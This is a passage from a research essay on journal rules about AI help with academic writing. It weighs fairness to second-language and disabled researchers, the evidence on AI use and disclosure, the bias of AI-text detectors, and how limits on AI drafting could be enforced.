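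Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since LLMs spread, and later evidence is indirect. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) examined 109,393 PLOS ONE articles published from 2019 to 2025. Articles whose first author worked outside the main English-speaking countries used to be 728 words shorter on average than the others, but by 2025 the difference was 443 words. The share of these articles with a co-author in an English-speaking country also fell, from 17.8% to 12.2%.

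These authors may no longer need a colleague abroad to fix their English. If so, they are more independent, but they may have lost someone who would also have questioned their argument. The study did not measure AI use, though, and the mix of authors also changed between 2022 and 2025, as articles from Asia rose by about half and those from non-English-speaking Europe fell by about a quarter.

### Paying a person to fix the English

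Journals have long advised authors with weak English to hire an editor. Pesquisa FAPESP (2024) describes a study of 736 biology journals, whose editors commonly recommend paid editing or translation. In the 2021 survey, Japanese researchers tended to pay for editing, while Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian researchers tended to ask for favours. Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers did neither for most of their papers, presumably because they lacked the money.

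August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, cite a finding that 59% of early-career Colombian researchers had paid for editing, although a premium service cost nearly half their average (presumably monthly) salary. They then compared a cheaper alternative, a version of GPT-4o, with a professional copyeditor on eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers.

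The model made 83 changes meant to improve readability. The team judged that 61% of them improved the text and 14% made it worse. The copyeditor made 21, and 90% were improvements. She also flagged seven passages whose meaning was unclear. The model flagged none, although it had been instructed to flag unclear text and leave it unchanged. The model also deleted ten pieces of key information, including citations.

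The sample is tiny and the model is two years old, so the percentages probably don't describe current tools. The unflagged passages matter more for the debate about drafting. A copyeditor who asks what a sentence means lets the author decide, but a tool that rewrites the sentence on a guess can give it a meaning the author didn't intend, and an author with limited English may not notice.

A journal that forbids AI polishing but accepts human editing still allows much the same help to authors who can pay an editor, and few authors in Dhaka or Kathmandu can afford one.

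### Who has taken up AI writing

Researchers with the most to gain have generally adopted AI writing fastest. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in the introductions and discussions of about two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, that share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The average share rose by 10.2 percentage points in China from the two years before ChatGPT's spread to the two years after, but by only 3.5 in the Netherlands, where people speak excellent English.

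Among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, the increase was larger for those who were junior, less cited, less published or at lower-ranked institutions. First authors usually write the draft, and among those in non-English-speaking countries, seniority made almost no difference. That is a little surprising if experienced researchers no longer lose time to English, as the 2021 survey suggests. Perhaps they still lose time, or perhaps they use the tools for other reasons.

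In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whole teams using 144,930 papers from PLOS and Nature journals. They matched recent papers with strong traces of AI writing to similar papers with weaker traces from the same journal and discipline. In PLOS journals, the teams whose papers had strong traces averaged 5.8 authors, compared with 6.1 for the other teams, and their members had been publishing for an average of 17.2 years, compared with 17.8. The difference in years of publishing was about the same in Nature journals, but the difference in team size there could be due to chance.

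Papers with more AI traces also received more citations in their first year. Larger teams usually attract more citations, but this advantage was smaller among papers with stronger traces. Zhang and colleagues warn that their design can't show cause, so the results don't establish that AI helps small, young teams compete with big ones, or that limits on drafting would hold them back. Younger researchers may adopt new tools sooner, and the traces may partly reflect an author's English or a professional editor's work. The study also left out single-author papers, so its findings on team size don't cover researchers who write alone.

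Neither study can separate drafting from translation or heavy polishing, so they show who uses AI to write but not how many of those people a support-only rule would affect.

### One researcher under three rules

Suppose the nap researcher thinks and takes notes in Portuguese. She needs 40 hours to write her paper in Portuguese, the same time an English-speaking colleague needs to write a similar one in English. Writing in English would take her 60 hours. These numbers are invented, but the 50% increase roughly matches the survey's figure for countries with moderate English proficiency.

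Under a ban that covers translation and polishing, the nap researcher spends the 60 hours and then pays an editor or risks rejection. Under a support-only rule, she writes in Portuguese, has a tool translate the text, and spends 5 hours checking the English against her original. If tools may draft freely, she and her colleague each spend 10 hours on notes and let a tool write the paper. The colleague checks the draft in 10 hours, while the nap researcher needs 15 because she reads English more slowly.

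| Rule | Nap researcher | English-speaking colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that includes polishing | 60 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Support-only, with translation | 45 hours | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| Free drafting | 25 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours |

Fairness is a strong argument against the ban, which leaves her whole disadvantage in place, but a much weaker one against the support-only rule. Unrestricted drafting saves her another 20 hours, but it saves her colleague 20 hours too, so it doesn't narrow the gap between them. The time saved may be a good reason to permit drafting, but that reason applies to everyone who dislikes writing, in whatever language.

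Writing in Portuguese may also help her think. If writing a discussion section helps a researcher find the flaw in her questionnaire, she is more likely to find it when writing in the language she thinks in than when trying to choose the right English prepositions.

The result depends on how quickly she can check a translation. If it took her 20 hours, the support-only rule would leave her as far behind as the ban does. *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* (Kourilova-Urbanczik, 2012) lists words that show how certain a claim is, such as "may" and "must", among the main difficulties for second-language writers. A tool could turn her cautious "talvez" into something firmer than "perhaps" without her noticing. Under the support-only rule, she can compare the translation with her own Portuguese sentence, but under free drafting she might have only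 a scribbled note.

### Composing in English from notes

A defender of free drafting could reply that many researchers never write a Portuguese version. They read in English, know the technical terms in English and go straight from notes to an English draft, so a rule that permits translation doesn't help them.

Many researchers whose first language isn't English probably compose directly in English. In 2020, only 3% of Portuguese scientists and 12% of Brazilian ones chose to publish in Portuguese, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study identifies a fall in the number of Brazilian scientific articles*. Amano and colleagues note that few languages other than English have an up-to-date scientific vocabulary. But publication figures don't show which language people compose in, and there seem to be no good figures on that.

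Under a support-only rule, these researchers can still write in bad English and have a tool correct it. The nap researcher could type "nurse not feel less sleepy, maybe because person judge bad the own tiredness, so questionnaire is weak measure." She has then chosen the claims, their order and how cautiously to state them. The rule requires the same of her colleague, who also has to turn notes into a full account.

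A rough draft by a researcher writing in a second language may look much like a native speaker's notes, so an editor who compared it with the finished text could mistake heavy correction for drafting. Detectors could make the same mistake. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a test in which most human-written letters were flagged after polishing. A fair rule that allowed AI support but not drafting would have to state that broken English, or a mixture of two languages, counts as the author's own words.

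She may also have difficulty with the structure of her paper. Kourilova-Urbanczik found that second-language writers often have trouble organizing information and making it flow the way English-speaking readers expect. Correcting her grammar won't fix that, and a tool that rearranges her argument may change its emphasis. She can ask the tool what seems out of place and move the paragraphs herself, but she will need to do this more often than her colleague.

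### Researchers with dyslexia and other disabilities

Translation helps the nap researcher because she writes well in Portuguese, but a dyslexic researcher may find writing hard in every language. Before LLMs were common, Wang and Piper (2022) interviewed 11 dyslexic adults, all current or former students at American universities, for *The Invisible Labor of Access in Academic Writing Practices*. The participants' editing tools failed on academic vocabulary, so they turned to people close to them for help. Reviewers took their mistakes as signs of laziness or haste.

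Taylor, Zaghi and Rankin argue in *Being Neurodivergent in Academia* that LLMs could help dyslexic scientists by refining what they write. A support-only rule allows that, and it could also let a researcher dictate her discussion section and have a tool tidy the transcript. But they report that many dyslexic scientists understand a problem as a network of connections and struggle to turn it into linear text, and the rule leaves that step to the author. For these researchers, the fairness argument counts against a support-only rule as well as a ban.

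Journals could make exceptions, but researchers would have to ask for them. Taylor and colleagues cite rates of specific learning differences of 0.9% among British academics in science and engineering and 5% among students, and they think low disclosure explains part of the gap. An exception that requires a diagnosis would miss many of the people it is meant to help.

Disabled researchers don't all want a tool to draft for them. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues (2026) interviewed one another about AI in their five-person American lab. They found it useful for emails and scheduling, especially when pain or inaccessible software slowed them down. All of them refused to use it for research writing, and the disabled researchers saw their own tone and perspective as part of their identity. Because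 the group is so small and its members research accessibility, their views can't be assumed to represent other researchers.

Other uses have little to do with drafting. In *I Don't Trust Any Professional Research Tool* (2026), blind and low-vision researchers describe using LLMs to read inaccessible PDFs. Only a ban on AI throughout the research process would prevent this. Evidence from students suggests wider use in writing. *The use of generative AI by students with disabilities in higher education* (2025) surveyed 124 students with disabilities, who used chatbots and rewriting tools for many kinds of academic writing.

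### When everyone writes American English

AI writing tools may also erase local ways of arguing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) points out that LLMs learn mostly from English text, especially Standard American English, and suggests that they steer second-language writers towards that dialect's norms. Liu and colleagues argue that a tool that makes standard scientific English easier to write may also narrow the variety of scientific expression.

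An AI tool can change the structure of a researcher's argument as well as her accent. Bennett, in *Discourses in Conflict*, studied over 400 Portuguese academic texts and found that they differed enough from English academic writing to cause serious problems for translators and for authors writing directly in English. If the nap researcher builds up slowly to her explanation of the sleepiness scores, a tool may move it to the first sentence. English-speaking readers will find the paragraph clearer, but they may miss the doubts that led her to that explanation.

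Editors and reviewers pushed authors towards standard English long before LLMs existed, so banning AI polishing would preserve little variety in how researchers write unless journals also stopped rejecting papers for their English. Otherwise, second-language writers would keep paying editors to make much the same changes.

A journal could instead publish the Portuguese text beside the English translation, so that readers who know Portuguese could see how she argued. Amano and colleagues want institutions to count publications in other languages when they assess scientists, which would give her a reason to write the original well. Publishing both texts works with a support-only rule because she has written a Portuguese text, but there would be none to publish if a tool drafted the English paper from her notes.

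## Can limits on drafting be enforced?

Under a support-only rule, the nap researcher may write her discussion section in Portuguese and have a tool translate it. Her editor sees only the English, which might look much the same if she had instead given the tool her table and asked it to write the discussion. Readers are also bad at spotting machine-written text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 people who knew the field. The participants felt confident in their guesses but couldn't reliably tell the human abstracts from those that a small LLM had written or edited.

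An editor who wants to enforce the rule therefore has to ask the author, run a detector or look for evidence outside the text.

### Journals with and without AI policies

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, December 2025) is the largest test of journals' AI policies. It covers 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. At the start of 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find.

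He and Bu estimated AI use for groups of papers, not individual ones, with a word-frequency calculation like that of Holzwarth and colleagues. They applied it to the adjectives in abstracts and also estimated how often LLMs use each one, so they could estimate the machine-written share rather than only a lower bound. If an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 2% of a group's sentences, the machine-written share is 25%. With many adjectives, the method finds the share that best fits all of them together.

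The estimated share rose steeply from 2023 onwards, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Three other methods of detecting AI text showed similar trends.

This is weaker evidence against limits on drafting than it seems, because hardly any of the policies tried to limit AI writing. Nearly all that permitted AI allowed it for writing and editing. The 27 journals with bans were too few to analyse separately, and the method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so the study doesn't show whether a support-only rule reduces drafting. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare journals before and after adoption, and some policies may have been too new to have had any effect.

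Their figures on disclosure are more damaging, since the policies did call for disclosure. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, declared AI help with the writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of the journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies prompted the disclosures.

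### What authors tell editors

He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they missed any declarations authors made on a submission form or in a cover letter. Two medical publishers have counted those declarations, and JAMA published both counts as research letters in January 2026.

*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts from 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them, even though the BMJ Group required every author to answer a question about it. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, reported that 87% of those who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing.

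In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues initially found that 2.7% of JAMA Network manuscripts disclosed AI use. Their January letter, which covered more than 105,000 manuscripts up to October 2025, put the figure at 3.3%. According to a MedPage Today report, reposted as Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), the rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over the period. About 68% of the disclosed uses were for language and only 5.5% were for drafting, so authors disclosed AI drafting in roughly one manuscript in 550.

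Actual use was almost certainly much higher. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that LLMs were used in 31% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, more than five times the BMJ rate. Authors may also be more willing to admit to editing with AI than to drafting with it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* cites a Springer Nature survey in which 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for generating drafts, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In a small sample of published disclosures, the ratio was about 23 to 1. The gap is large, though the ratios aren't strictly comparable because the survey asked whether researchers had ever used AI in these ways, while each disclosure covers a single paper.

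Authors disclose AI use far more often where a venue makes disclosure routine. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, which encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use. ICLR 2027 made the section mandatory. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read 160 of the new statements and found none in which authors reported using no AI. In 24, authors reported that AI had done some of the research largely on its own.

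Machine-learning researchers are probably more relaxed about AI than doctors are, so a medical journal couldn't expect doctors to be as candid on a new form. A high disclosure rate also doesn't mean that the statements are informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. According to the statement, the LLM had played no part in the ideas or the experiments.

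### Why authors keep quiet

Some authors don't know they have anything to declare. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* suggests that authors disagree about which uses count. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose various uses. On average, the respondents thought authors should disclose AI-drafted text only sometimes, and considered disclosing AI-generated hypotheses more important. They also wanted more disclosure when the human had contributed little, but the answer to a question like "Did you use AI?" doesn't show how much the human contributed.

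In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford quotes Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, who calls failing to disclose AI use "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. But Glynn also blames publishers for exempting "light editing" without saying where it ends.

Other authors know the rule but expect to be penalized for following it. *The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann on how people judge professors, analysts, managers and others who disclose using AI. People trusted them less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* adds that trust fell even when the AI was used only for proofreading. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

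Let *d* be the trust an author loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount she loses if someone exposes her, and *p* the chance of that happening. Staying silent costs her less on average if

p · e < d

If being found out would hurt a researcher three times as much as disclosing her AI use, she is better off staying silent unless her chance of being found out is more than one in three. Harsher treatment of disclosed AI use can backfire because it makes disclosure worse for her, which gives her more reason to stay silent.

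Researchers may not react like the people in these experiments. The machine-learning readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues rated LLM-edited abstracts above purely human ones and fully generated abstracts lowest. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries, found that readers of a research blog did not distrust text they knew to be AI-generated. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that a cancer-research publisher had sent fewer AI-flagged papers to reviewers, which *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) interpreted as bias against authors who state their AI use. But the flags came from a detector, not from authors' statements, and the flagged papers may have been weaker.

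Nobody seems to have tested whether a disclosure statement alone changes how human reviewers rate a paper. Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use. They had six models review versions of 150 ICLR submissions that differed only in the statement about AI. A statement that AI had polished the writing made no significant difference for any model. Three of the six gave lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the main text. In a simulated conference with one AI reviewer, those three also rejected some papers they would otherwise have accepted. The share they rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the share they would have rejected anyway on a second reading.

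The experiment can't show how much of that penalty was for the drafting, because the same statement also mentioned the experiments. Leysen and colleagues, who disclose that Claude drafted their own text, suggest that conferences could collect the statements but not show them to AI reviewers. That would lower *d* during review, though readers would still see the statement once the paper was published.

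### What a detector can show

An AI-text detector estimates from the wording of a passage whether an LLM produced it. The best ones now rarely flag text written without AI. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 18,467 abstracts that the American Association for Cancer Research had received before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly flagged 40 of them (0.22%). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, when only an "AI" label for the whole text counts as a flag, but much higher rates when a "mixed" label counts too.

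Those tests used text from before ChatGPT, but many authors who obey a support-only rule today use a tool to polish their writing. Suppose a journal with such a rule receives 10,000 manuscripts. The 0.22% in the table comes from the cancer journals, and I invented the other numbers.

| What the author did | Manuscripts | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a tool draft the text (forbidden) | 500 | 80% | 400 |
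| Wrote without AI (allowed) | 5,500 | 0.22% | 12 |
| Wrote it, then had a tool polish it (allowed) | 4,000 | 30% | 1,200 |

The detector flags 1,612 manuscripts, of which 1,212 (75%) come from authors who followed the rule. At a journal that bans AI polishing as well as drafting, the same detector would wrongly flag only 12. Detectors therefore work best for a total ban, which is also the rule that burdens second-language writers most.

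A better detector wouldn't solve this problem. If a tool produces the same paragraph from the nap researcher's broken English as from her notes, any detector that reads only the paragraph must give the same answer for both. In practice the two paragraphs will often differ somewhat, so a detector might do better than guessing, but that isn't enough to accuse anyone. Evanko and Di Natale say their detector could not separate generated text from translated or edited text.

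The accused author also has no specific evidence to rebut. A plagiarism checker shows the passage supposedly copied, whereas a detector returns only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. Akpinar and colleagues report that the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student in 2025 over exam answers that faculty reviewers judged similar to ChatGPT's. The student maintained that he had used AI only to check his grammar. Even if that was true, he could hardly have proved it from the text.

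### Second-language writers and false accusations

Many detectors look for predictable wording, which is common in LLM output but also in writing by people with a limited English vocabulary. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98%. The detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. Turnitin later reported that its detector showed a significant gap between the two groups only for texts under 300 words, which would still include many abstracts.

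*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, August 2026) reports a much larger test, using 135,389 documents that second-language writers had sent to an editing company, along with the versions that human editors returned. 13 freely available detectors flagged anywhere from almost none to all of the documents from before ChatGPT.

| Detector | Flagged before human editing | Flagged after human editing |
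|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Park and colleagues used one cut-off for all 13 detectors, and better tuning would lower the worst figures. They didn't test commercial detectors, and they included no machine-written text, so a detector that flagged nobody may also fail to detect machine-written text. Still, bias against second-language writers isn't inevitable, and an editor who picks a detector without checking for it could do great harm. Another problem is that human editing can raise an honest author's score on one detector and lower it on another.

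Even a detector that makes few mistakes can affect how people write. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a warning about a "style tax": researchers who fear a false accusation may write flatter prose.

### arXiv's penalty for carelessness

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty that doesn't depend on knowing who drafted the text. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what an LLM produced, they lose the right to submit for a year. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will take them. 404 Media quotes examples from Thomas Dietterich, who announced the penalty, including invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note to replace the illustrative data in a table with real numbers.

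arXiv's rule is against negligence. Research Information notes that arXiv does not prohibit AI help with manuscripts, so the nap researcher could have a tool draft her whole paper without risking a penalty if she checked it properly. Someone who wrote every sentence herself could still be banned for a year if she used a chatbot's reference list without looking at it.

arXiv does use detection software, but only to find papers that deserve a closer look. CERN Courier (2026) reports that readers can also file complaints about papers already online. All co-authors normally share responsibility, which gives each of them a reason to read the references. In a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would instead leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline the person responsible. The requirement for prior peer review applies in some cases and not others, and it typically ends after three accepted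 papers.

The penalty catches only the crudest carelessness. If the nap researcher accepts the grogginess explanation without thinking about it, her paper contains no proof of that. Fabricated references will also become rarer as tools get better at looking papers up, which will leave arXiv with less evidence even though authors may be checking no more than before. Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that its technical countermeasures also become outdated quickly, because both the tools and their users keep changing.

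### Drafting histories, questions and spot checks

A journal that wants to know who wrote the first draft could ask for the saved versions of the document. In the nap researcher's case, these might show a Portuguese discussion section that grew and changed over two weeks before an English one appeared. Mirończuk cites Hu's argument that journals should prefer documented workflows like this to a detector's score.

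Document histories are most useful to honest authors who need to clear their names, and less useful as a requirement for everyone. A researcher who drafts on paper may have nothing to show, and many people would hate to let an editor read their false starts. A history also shows when words appeared in the document, not where the ideas came from. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that an early disclosure can serve some of the same purpose, because an author who has already declared how she used AI can point to that record if a detector flags her.

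Questioning authors tests whether they understand their paper, rather than who drafted it. Mirończuk argues that authors need "authorial warrant" for their claims, meaning they can understand, justify and defend them. The practical test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning. An editor could ask the nap researcher why she prefers her explanation of the sleepiness scores to grogginess, and what result would change her mind. If she answers well, she understands her discussion section, whoever drafted it. Mirończuk doesn't require that she could have written it from scratch.

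Questioning authors about their paper can't enforce a ban on drafting, but it does test their understanding, which the ban is largely meant to protect. Universities already do this when they examine doctoral candidates in person. Journals would find it harder because authors could use a tool to write their answers, and a live conversation in English would put second-language researchers at a disadvantage.

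Spot checks would keep the cost down. If a journal checks a share *a* of its papers and a check exposes a rule-breaker with probability *c*, breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when

a · c · P > G

where *P* is the penalty and *G* is what the author gains. In the earlier example, free drafting saved an English-speaking author 20 hours a paper. Say that a one-year ban feels to her like losing 1,000 hours of work and that a check exposes half of the rule-breakers. Then the journal has to check just over 4% of its papers, or about 80 of the 2,000 manuscripts that *Learning, Media and Technology* expects this year.

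That seems manageable, but only because the calculation assumes a severe penalty, and a journal shouldn't impose one just because a drafting history looks odd. If the penalty were equivalent to 100 hours, the journal would have to check 40% of its papers. No one appears to have tested drafting histories, author questioning or spot checks at journals, so nobody knows how many rule-breakers they would expose or how many honest authors they would wrongly implicate.

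### Rules that rely on honesty

A defender of limits on drafting can reply that research has always depended on rules nobody polices. Editors don't watch researchers collect data, and they rarely check who deserves authorship. According to the MedPage Today report, Perlis made a similar point about AI disclosure, saying that journals "simply have to trust authors to be honest". Requarth's graduate programme also relied on trust when it adopted its thesis ban.

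The closest thing to a test of this reply involved reviewers. In late 2023, the cancer-research association's journals forbade them to use generative AI. The number of reports that the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34, a drop of about a quarter (Evanko and Di Natale report more than half in their abstract). The number then began rising again as before. The counts are small, but they suggest that some reviewers complied, and that either the effect soon wore off or new users outnumbered those who had complied.

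Unenforced rules are also unfair to the people who follow them. If a support-only rule adds 20 hours of work to each paper, an honest researcher will spend 200 more hours than a dishonest colleague on ten papers. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer the colleague. The honest researcher may put up with this for a while, but probably not once she believes everyone else is cheating.

A researcher who follows a norm that can't be enforced is better off if she gains something from writing the draft herself. A doctoral student who believes that drafting teaches her to interpret results has a reason to do it even when nobody checks. A senior researcher who is asked to write her own methods section so that future historians have an authentic record has much less reason. Unenforceable norms are therefore most likely to survive where they are also good advice, which a supervisor can give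 without accusing anyone.

Specific wording can also make a rule easier to enforce. An author asked to disclose "substantial" AI use can stay silent and tell herself that hers wasn't substantial. But if the submission form asks whether a tool wrote the first version of any passage, she has to answer truthfully or lie. The BMJ Group's experience shows that a compulsory question won't make everyone candid, but its question was about AI use in general, which an honest author could more easily misunderstand.
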